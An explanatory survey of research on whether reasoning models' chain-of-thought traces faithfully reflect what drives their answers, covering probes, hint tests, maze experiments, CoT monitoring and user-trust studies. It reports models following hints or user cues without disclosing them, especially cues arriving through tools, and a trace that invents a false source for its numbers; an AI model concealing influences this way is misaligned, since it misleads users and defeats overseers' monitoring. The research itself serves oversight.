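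The other experiment used *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations. The researchers took the average activations for steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They then added the difference to the model's activations during correct self-checks that it had ignored before giving a wrong answer. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. Steering didn't change the wording of the checks, so a reader couldn't have told from the text whether the model would use them.

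### What this test can say about a bare "hmm"

When a reasoning step has no numbers to alter, such as "hmm", Zhao and colleagues delete the sentence and see whether the probability of the answer changes. For everyday questions, where numbers are rare, they had GPT-5 rewrite steps to make them false, for instance by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". Altering the numbers in a sentence such as "Wait, 2:20 plus 50 minutes is 3:10" tests the sum but not the effect of "wait", which stays in place.

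Deletion doesn't fully solve the problem, because the method makes the model answer straight after the step. If a "hmm" affects the answer, it probably does so through the reasoning that follows it. In the flight example, the model had reached 3:35 by a slip in arithmetic when it wrote "Hmm, wait". If it is forced to answer at that point, it will probably give 3:35 with or without the hesitation, so the hesitation will score near zero. But suppose the researchers let the model continue 100 times from each version, and it finds the slip 80 times with the "Hmm, wait" and 30 times without. The hesitation would then raise the chance of finding the slip by 50 percentage points, and the True-Thinking Score would miss that effect.

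A low score for a "hmm" means the word doesn't directly change the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path. Generating many continuations with and without the word would be a better test, but this takes a lot of compute for large models with long traces.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

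A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, given only part of its trace. They also cut traces off and forced the model to answer. Finally, they had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which option, if any, the model had settled on. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as if undecided when its answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

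The gap between the probe and the monitor depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the two improved more or less together. The researchers measured the gap by comparing how fast the two accuracy curves rise, with 0 meaning that the answer shows up in the trace as fast as it forms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so much of its gap remained even on hard questions.

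On a question about the meaning of the phrase "New World Order", the probe predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the trace begins. The model still writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, so this hesitation does not seem to affect the answer. On another question, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe at first predicts the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model writes about the difference between the versions, and the probe switches to another option at around the same point, so this self-correction does seem to reflect a real change.

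To see which kind is more typical, the researchers had Gemini label every step that backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realization. In their abstract they write that such "inflection points" occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but their figures show a weaker pattern. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it in 215 of 522 responses. These contained 0.020 inflection points per step, against 0.045 in the rest. For backtracking alone, the ratio was three to one. But if the two groups had equally long traces, nearly a quarter of all inflection points would come from responses in which the probe's confidence stayed high.

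The timing is also unclear. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one, as if the text reflected a change that had just happened. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the inflection points tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed with the size of the window, and the researchers conclude that no simple rule links inflection points to jumps in confidence.

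### Deliberating over a refusal

When a user asks for something that might be harmful, a trace often weighs reasons to help against reasons to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether this weighing affects what the model does. They gave four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters both harmful requests and harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse.

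A probe on the activations at the first token of the trace already predicted well whether the model would refuse or answer. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself barely helped predict the outcome, so the signal was in the activations. This signal rose sharply as the model finished reading the request.

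A predictable outcome can still depend on the steps that lead to it, so the researchers also intervened on the traces. They had three other models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Wherever a trace switched from leaning one way to leaning the other, they cut it off before and after the switch and generated 100 final responses from each point. If at least 95% of the responses from before the switch had the same outcome, they called the outcome locked.

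Most traces contained no swings. Of the swings that did occur, between 72.8% and 76.6%, depending on the model, came when the outcome was already fixed. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the final response. The few that did nearly always moved the response in the direction the wording suggested.

The text of a trace can still affect safety. Turning reasoning on changed the usual response to up to 30% of requests, though no model became both less willing to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Adding a short safety reminder to the start of the trace cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Most of the later back-and-forth in these models' traces seems to have little effect on the outcome.

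### How both results can be true

Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of course usually reflect real uncertainty, while Ri and colleagues find that most of them come too late to matter. The same trace can support both findings because the studies classify changes differently. For example, a model might change course at steps 5, 20, 30 and 40 of a 50-step response whose outcome is open until step 10 and fixed from then on. Boppana and colleagues classify whole responses, so they would count all four changes as part of an uncertain response. Ri and colleagues classify each change at the moment it happens, so they would count three of the four as coming after the outcome was settled.

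The tasks also differ. Deciding whether to refuse a request often means recognizing what kind of request it is, so it is closer to a recall question than to a problem in organic chemistry. Boppana and colleagues found early commitment on recall questions, and Ri and colleagues describe the two sets of results as complementary. The models also differ greatly in size, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues found that the larger models' answers were readable earliest, probably because those models had already learned more of them.

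Finally, hesitation markers and switches between refusing and complying can occur separately. A model can write "wait" while checking a date, or switch between refusing and complying without any hesitation marker. Neither study measures what fraction of "wait"s in ordinary use have no effect on the answer.

A change of course is best read as weak evidence that the model was uncertain at some point, and weaker evidence that it was still uncertain when it wrote the words. This fits d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's view that such shifts are symptoms of unstable behavior. A symptom can be a sign of uncertainty without helping to resolve it. The words deserve more weight on a difficult multi-step problem than on a question the model could have answered at once.

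### The argument against calling traces "thoughts"

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge the field to stop treating traces as human-like thought, and they prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They argue that when training rewards only right answers, nothing guarantees that the trace leads logically to the answer. People skim a long trace, recognize phrases that a person might use, and assume the reasoning is sound. This gives them unwarranted confidence, and it leads researchers to study the length and style of traces as if these measured thinking.

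They are especially critical of the "aha moment". They argue that "aha" marks a sudden change in a person's mind, but that a model has no such inner state and all that changes after the word is that its input is one token longer. This argument overlooks that what a transformer's layers compute can change abruptly as the text grows, even though the model carries forward only the text and what those layers have computed from it. Something like that seems to have happened in the Python example. Whether an "aha" accompanies such a change can't be determined from the architecture and has to be tested by experiment.

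As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes a right answer more likely:

P(model solves T | T + A) > P(model solves T | T)

Training would then teach the model to generate a suitable A for each task. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. They offer this idea as speculation, but it usefully separates the claim that a trace helps the model from the claim that the trace means the same thing to the model as it does to us.

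Their position is narrower than the paper's tone suggests. It covers only raw traces, not summaries or calls to outside tools. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model, which would include the True-Thinking Score. They also accept that a trace may contain passages that people can correctly interpret as reasoning, but they argue that this "may be accidental", so users shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

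### Mazes and mismatched traces

Their strongest evidence comes from models trained to solve mazes. The steps of a search procedure can be checked exactly, which is hard to do with reasoning in natural language. *Beyond A\** (2024) had already shown that models learn to solve mazes better from examples that include the steps of a search algorithm called A\*. Most of the models trained this way reproduced sequences of thousands of tokens without error in over 90% of the paper's test mazes.

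A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next. For each square n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves still needed, in this case the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. It explores the square with the lowest f, adds the neighboring squares to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. A square three moves from the start, two columns and four rows from the goal, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The trace is a record of every square the algorithm adds or explores, with its costs.

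Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained some models on only the mazes and their solutions, and others on the correct A* search traces as well. For a third group, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a well-formed trace from a different maze, followed by its own correct solution. If traces help because of their content, the shuffled ones should not help.

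Models trained on shuffled traces did no worse than models trained on correct ones. On new mazes of the type used in training, models trained on solutions alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on shuffled traces. On a second type of maze, the models trained on correct traces succeeded 56.2% of the time and those trained on shuffled traces 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid search of the maze they were given.

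A mixture of correct and shuffled traces did worse than either kind alone, until the shuffled share became large. The researchers infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Another possible explanation is that the extra tokens give a model more room to compute, whatever they contain. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Even models trained on correct traces could give a correct solution with an invalid trace. In the first type of maze, 97.7% of correct solutions came with a fully valid trace, a closer connection than one might expect from the paper's argument. On mazes harder than any in training, the share fell to 51.8%. In the second type of maze, reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid solutions raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct solutions with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the first type, trace validity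 stayed high.

Trace length was no better as a sign of effort. On familiar mazes, it closely tracked the length of the A* search (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on unfamiliar mazes the relationship disappeared (0.02). Kambhampati and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no walls separated the start from the goal, yet a model trained on complicated mazes often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

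### From maze solvers to deployed models

The maze experiments show that a model can benefit from a trace whose content is irrelevant. They don't show that deployed models' traces are irrelevant, and there is reason to doubt it because those models are trained differently. In the shuffled examples, the trace contains no information about the maze, so training pushes the model to ignore its content. A model like DeepSeek-R1 is first trained on human text, in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever traces led to right answers, and in a long calculation the useful traces will often be those with correct intermediate results.

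Evidence from larger models also counts against the strongest reading, that the content of a trace makes no difference to the answer. Zhao and colleagues found a minority of steps where changing a number greatly changes the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a monitor reading DeepSeek-R1's text could follow the answer about as fast as a probe could extract it from the activations, which would be surprising if the text were only a scaffold with no readable content.

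The maze result, however, isn't confined to tiny models. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, and reported broadly similar results. Kambhampati and colleagues cite other work where language models fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning steps, paired with right answers, did better on question answering than models fine-tuned on correct steps. But in these experiments too, researchers put the faulty traces into the training data. The results show that a model can learn to tolerate faulty traces, but it might still have used better ones if it had been trained on them.

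The evidence supports Kambhampati and colleagues' more modest claim that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument. Neither a right answer nor a familiar phrase like "hmm" is therefore enough to show that the reasoning was sound. But their advice to stop looking for meaning in traces altogether goes further than the evidence, because some steps do affect the answer in the way a reader would expect. Finding out which ones requires an experiment on the particular model and task.

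## Checking whether the trace reports what drove the answer

A trace can affect an answer without reporting what caused it. In the maze experiments, shuffled traces greatly raised accuracy although they contained nothing about the maze being solved. A trace can also report the cause accurately without affecting the answer. If a shopping assistant always picks the first laptop and writes "taking the first in the list", the trace is accurate even if the model would have picked the same laptop without writing it.

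Researchers often blur this distinction. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

Because the true cause of an answer is usually unknown, researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint test

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
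2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions where the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces for those questions mention the hint.

Suppose a researcher does this with 100 four-option questions. With the hint added, the model keeps its answer on 56 questions, switches to the hinted option on 36, and to one of the other two options on 8. Of the 36 traces that end at the hinted option, 16 mention the hint, a raw disclosure rate of 44%.

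Some of those 36 answers would have changed anyway, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. The 8 moves to options that the hint didn't name give an idea of how many. They cover two options, so chance accounts for about 4 moves per option, and presumably for about 4 of the moves to the hinted option as well. That leaves 32 moves that the hint caused. Leaving out a hint that had no effect isn't unfaithful, so the corrected rate is 16/32, or 50%. With n options, m moves to the hinted option, r moves to other options and d traces that mention the hint, the formula is

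corrected rate = d / (m − r/(n − 2))

This assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options and that the model never mentioned the hint when it made one. The first assumption often fails. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. So if a hint points to the right answer, chance may explain far more of the moves than an even spread would suggest.

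Measuring the chance moves directly is safer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question 200 or 500 times without a hint, depending on the model, to see how often the model picks the target option anyway. Suppose reruns of the 100 invented questions showed the model moving to the hinted option 12 times without a hint. The hint would then explain only 24 of the 36 moves, and the disclosure rate would be 16/24, or 67%. The same traces can therefore yield 44%, 50% or 67%, and none of these methods identifies which moves were due to chance. The test also misses every case where a hint strengthened an answer the model already preferred, because the answer doesn't change.

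### Early results

The method goes back to a 2023 study of language models by Turpin and colleagues, before there were reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that these influenced the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 exam questions from MMLU and science questions from GPQA. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the work, some of their six kinds of hint looked well-meaning, such as a user's tentative opinion or a symbol marking the desired answer in a series of examples. Others were plainly improper, such as a message that the model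 had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. When the models seemed to rely on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's trace mentioned it 39% of the time.

Those two figures became the standard evidence that traces are unfaithful. They describe two models from early 2025, and later results vary much more.

### Results from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from the same two sources and the same six categories of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those where the only "hint" was the order of the options. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size poorly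 predicted it.

The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. The table also includes a second method, which searched each trace for telltale words such as "professor", then passed only those without them to a panel of three models.

| What the hint states | Cases | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Disclosed, by word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option earlier | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
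| A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags on the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

In the professor row, the disclosure rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. Nearly all of those traces passed the word search or the panel, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the argument *depended* on the professor, found that it did in little more than half. A model can mention the professor's opinion in its trace, set it aside, work through the options, and arrive at the professor's answer. Readers would then know about the hint but would probably conclude that it made no difference.

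Young suggests that models disclose improper hints more often because developers train them to flag ethical violations. The wording may also contribute, since Young's version of the improper hint explicitly told the model to use the information. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a more generous judge. Young's formula also does not correct for chance, and doing so would raise the rates somewhat. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

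Whether a hint is correct may also affect whether the trace acknowledges it. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only wrong answers as hints, as Young's does, could therefore overstate how often traces acknowledge hints in general. But a model given a helpful hint may have solved the puzzle on its own, so part of the gap could come from chance changes of the kind METR found.

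In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They measured how often a model followed a simple wrong hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often it gave the same wrong answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, which also did well in Young's test, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is presumably based on reasoning summaries, which may have omitted some mentions of the hint.

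A model's tendency to follow hints and its tendency to omit them are separate. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often in Dhoot and Hao's test but was in the middle of the range for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but followed hints only moderately often. The share of all hinted cases with undisclosed influence is

P(answer follows hint) × (1 − disclosure rate)

If a model follows half of the hints it is given and discloses 40% of those it follows, a hint influences its answer without being disclosed in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. A model that follows 10% of hints and discloses none has a lower disclosure rate, but undisclosed hints influence its answer in only 10% of cases.

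### Hints that arrive through a tool

Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how the hint's location affects whether the trace discloses it. They used 15 open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The scenarios call for a judgment rather than a correct answer. In one, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also receives evidence of the user's political leaning. This evidence appears in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer the leaning.

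The researchers counted a trace as disclosing a preference's influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, rather than just mentioning it. All 15 models disclosed this influence less often when the same text came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the preference was implicit. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but for the Qwen 3.5 models this was mostly because they disclosed less when the text came from the user.

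Here too, some answers probably matched the cue by chance, since each preference has only two sides and about half of the answers matched overall. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap because the result was consistent across 15 models, though it could affect the absolute rates.

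This is the most worrying result of the group for anyone overseeing an agent. A user who has just stated her politics can suspect that the answer reflects them, but she is less likely to do so if the model got them from her browsing history.

### What a trace can reveal despite leaving out the hint

METR, which treats the trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative, argues that the hint test is too demanding. A model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason for the trace to mention the hint. If the hint is instead a riddle or a long sum, the model has to work it out, and the work should be visible in the trace.

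To test this, METR used maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. A right answer after a hint was therefore almost certainly due to the hint rather than chance. METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty and estimated how likely the model was to solve each one if it had to answer immediately. It classed a hint as requiring a written trace if that probability was 1% or less.

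It then judged the traces by two standards. *Strict* faithfulness requires the trace to acknowledge the hint. A trace can also meet the *relaxed* standard by showing every major step of the reasoning. In METR's example, the hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, gets 16, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is and answers 23. The trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. It passes the relaxed one because a reader can see exactly how the model reached 23 and that it never solved the original problem.

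Traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B were unreliable by the strict standard, even when the hints were difficult. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures, none of them certain, in 21,272 traces where using the hint required written steps. Its automated detector could also usually detect hint use that the trace didn't acknowledge.

This is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR forcefully instructed the models to use them. METR acknowledges that this may have made the models mention hints more often. It also calls hint use a "rather strained" stand-in for the dangerous behaviour that overseers care about. The claim doesn't extend to influences that need no working out, and METR's examples of these include flattering the user and considering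 a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé. Traces are therefore more useful for detecting an elaborate plan to sabotage code than for finding out whether a job applicant's age counted against her.

Dhoot and Hao's results on newer models support METR's main finding. When the hint required a calculation, the rate at which models followed it without disclosing it was at most 5 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, compared with up to 38 points for simple hints. Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have been unable to work out the hint without writing the steps, or may just have been less inclined to follow a complicated hint.

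They also measured how much each model needed its trace by comparing its accuracy at decoding a hint with and without the trace. Most models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. Nearly all the models could solve short deductive puzzles without written steps, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B couldn't. So a task that forces one model to write out its steps may not force another to, and there will probably be fewer such tasks as models improve.

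In every combination of model and task, the model mentioned at least 70% of the hints it followed, even where it could have decoded the hint without a trace. Dhoot and Hao aren't sure why. They warn that a model that writes out its steps without needing to might stop doing so under training pressure.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test on different grounds in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026). They argue that it counts incomplete traces as unfaithful, when any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a transformer. Many of the traces that the test flagged counted as faithful on other measures, and for some models more than half did.

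How much this helps depends on those other measures, which have their own problems. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) checked one common type of measure against human annotations. This type removes steps from a trace one at a time and scores the trace as more faithful the more the answer's probability changes. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, it scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest this may be because a model that really solved the problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. Even if an answer depends heavily on a trace, the trace may therefore be a poor account of where the answer came from.

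Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is still useful, but it matters what the trace leaves out. A trace that omits how the model recalled a formula is harmlessly incomplete. But if the answer would have been different without the professor's remark, a trace that omits this leaves out what readers most need to know when deciding whether to trust the answer.

An omission doesn't mean the rest of the trace is made up. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that unfaithful traces are often not pure rationalizations written after the decision. Statements in a trace usually serve some function, and mentioning the hint may serve none. The hint could sway close judgments at several points in reasoning that does help produce the answer.

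A trace can also help people predict what a model will do, and so catch a harmful action before it happens, even if it misstates the model's reasons. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, but this doesn't establish whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### Why tone doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a user is choosing between two boilers. Boiler A costs £2,400 plus £90 a year for servicing, and boiler B costs £2,050 plus £120 a year. She adds that her brother-in-law, a plumber, likes B. An invented trace reads:

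> Over ten years, A comes to £2,400 plus £900, so £3,300. B is £2,050 plus £1,200, so £3,150. Hmm, wait, that's not right. It's £3,250. So they're only £50 apart and cost doesn't really decide it. Maybe B, since it's the newer design.

The hesitation comes just before the model corrects a real mistake, and without the correction the user would have read that B saves her £150. Suppose that when she changes one word, so that her brother-in-law likes A, the model corrects the same mistake but recommends A for its longer track record. His opinion decided the recommendation both times, and neither trace mentions him. The hesitation was about the arithmetic, so it is not evidence of whether the trace is complete.

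A confident derivation can be just as misleading. Angdembay and colleagues published two traces in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answers the same maths question with and without a hint. Without the hint, the model picks E. With a hint toward the correct option, B, it writes a coherent derivation of B and never mentions the hint. The researchers note that this trace looks no different from genuine reasoning.

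Trace length has received more attention than tone, but it is a weak guide to whether a trace is faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Young compared whole models and found no consistent relationship. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and a disclosure rate of 56.9%, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 tokens and a rate of 84.9%. In Angdembay and colleagues' sample of 633 traces, using the number of steps to identify the unfaithful trace in a pair worked 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

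No study seems to compare the hesitation and tone of traces that disclose a hint with those of traces that omit it, so the closest evidence is indirect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counted hedging words in several models' reasoning about moral questions. QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, yet it also showed the most signs of committing to an answer early and the least thorough checking. It also had the second-lowest disclosure rate in Young's test. But this is one model in two unrelated experiments, and other models might not fit the pattern.

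Simply comparing the faithfulness of hesitant traces with that of other traces could also be misleading, because hard questions tend to produce both hesitation and errors. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the traces annotators marked as unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, so hesitant traces could look less faithful on average just because the questions were harder.

A fair test would take traces with the same question, hint and final answer, and compare how many hesitation markers appear in those that mention the hint and those that don't. The count should leave out sentences about the hint itself, since "hmm, the professor says C" would otherwise count as both a disclosure and a hesitation. Young has published the raw outputs and the judges' labels, so a first version would need no new hint experiments. It would have to compare traces across different questions, though, because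 Young ran each question only once with each hint.

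## Measuring what a visible trace does to trust and reliance

Readers can't tell from a trace's tone whether it omits the factors that decided the answer, but they will probably react to the trace anyway. They may find the system more trustworthy, follow its advice more often, or spot an error they would otherwise have missed. A study needs to measure these effects separately.

### How to design the study

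A company that wants to know whether its model's traces help people judge answers to physics questions needs to randomly assign some participants to see answers with traces and others to see them without. Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the answers and when each answer appears. If the company only showed traces to 100 people and found that most of them trusted the system, it couldn't tell whether they would have trusted the answers just as much without traces.

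The study also needs wrong answers, and the researchers need to know how many there are. Let r be the share of answers that are right, A_R the share of right answers that participants accept, and A_W the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

accuracy = r × A_R + (1 − r) × (1 − A_W)

Imagine that participants accept 60% of all answers without a trace and 75% with one, regardless of whether the answers are right. If the system is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, although the trace has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, accuracy stays at 50%. In that case the formula simplifies to

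accuracy = ½ + ½ × (A_R − A_W)

and only the gap between the two acceptance rates matters.

Researchers should report both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a group that accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has the same 60% accuracy as a group that accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A hospital would probably prefer the first group, and a film recommendation service might prefer the second.

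Participants also shouldn't be able to check the answers easily, because someone who can solve the problem herself has little need for a trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to find the answer. Those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, so the questions seem to have been hard enough.

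Finally, participants need a reason to look for errors. Palod and colleagues paid $0.25 for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee. Other studies offered weaker incentives. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) promised a bonus to participants who correctly estimated their own score, however low, and then paid it to everyone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) paid a flat $3.75, so its participants may have been less careful than people with something at stake.

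### More trust without better scores

In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, 559 people solved ten problems modeled on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right half the time. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw the full raw trace before the answer, and a third saw a reasoning summary with the answer.

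| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

Both groups that saw reasoning reported more trust than the answer-only group, but neither solved more problems. The full-trace group solved significantly fewer.

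The study can't show that the trace caused that lower score, because the full-trace condition differed in two other ways. The other two conditions used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. They also hid the smaller model's answer behind a button that participants could press after the trace had finished. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but their explanations may have differed, and the smaller model may have given worse replies to participants' follow-up questions.

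Fernandes and colleagues reasonably argue that the button should have helped, if anything, because it gave people a chance to think before they saw the answer. But it may also have led some people to guess the model's answer from a long and confusing trace. Only an experiment that varies the model, the trace and the button separately could settle this.

The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, while the difference in scores was well within what chance would produce. But the summary group also rated the reasoning after every problem, and took an average of 59 minutes, compared with 43 for the answer-only group. Those repeated ratings might themselves have affected how people felt about the system.

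The scores don't show whether the full-trace group followed the model more often when it was wrong or less often when it was right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 5, so the researchers interpret the group's score of 5.46 as a sign of deference. Participants' own descriptions give this some support. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. The share who said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's was 20.8% in the full-trace group and 28.6% in the summary group. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

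Seeing the reasoning didn't help people recognize their own mistakes either. In all three groups, average confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for right answers than for wrong ones. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the full-trace group overestimated its score by more almost entirely because it scored lower. The different model and the button could also explain the lower score, which makes the larger overestimate weaker evidence than it looks.

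Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who rated the system as more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, even after accounting for trust. The researchers suggest that people took a pleasant interaction as a sign that they were doing well. This is only a correlation, and ratings of enjoyment and trust were closely related (r = 0.65).

### Do traces persuade, inform, or both?

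Palod and colleagues come closer to answering this question. They randomly assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions and showed each person eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Depending on the condition, participants saw the answer alone or with the raw trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations and arguments. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong.

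The published figures make it possible to test that phrase. The paper reports accuracy and recall, which here means the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Therefore

wrong answers accepted = 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall)

For the raw trace this gives 1 − (2 × 0.604 − 0.760) = 0.552, or about 55%.

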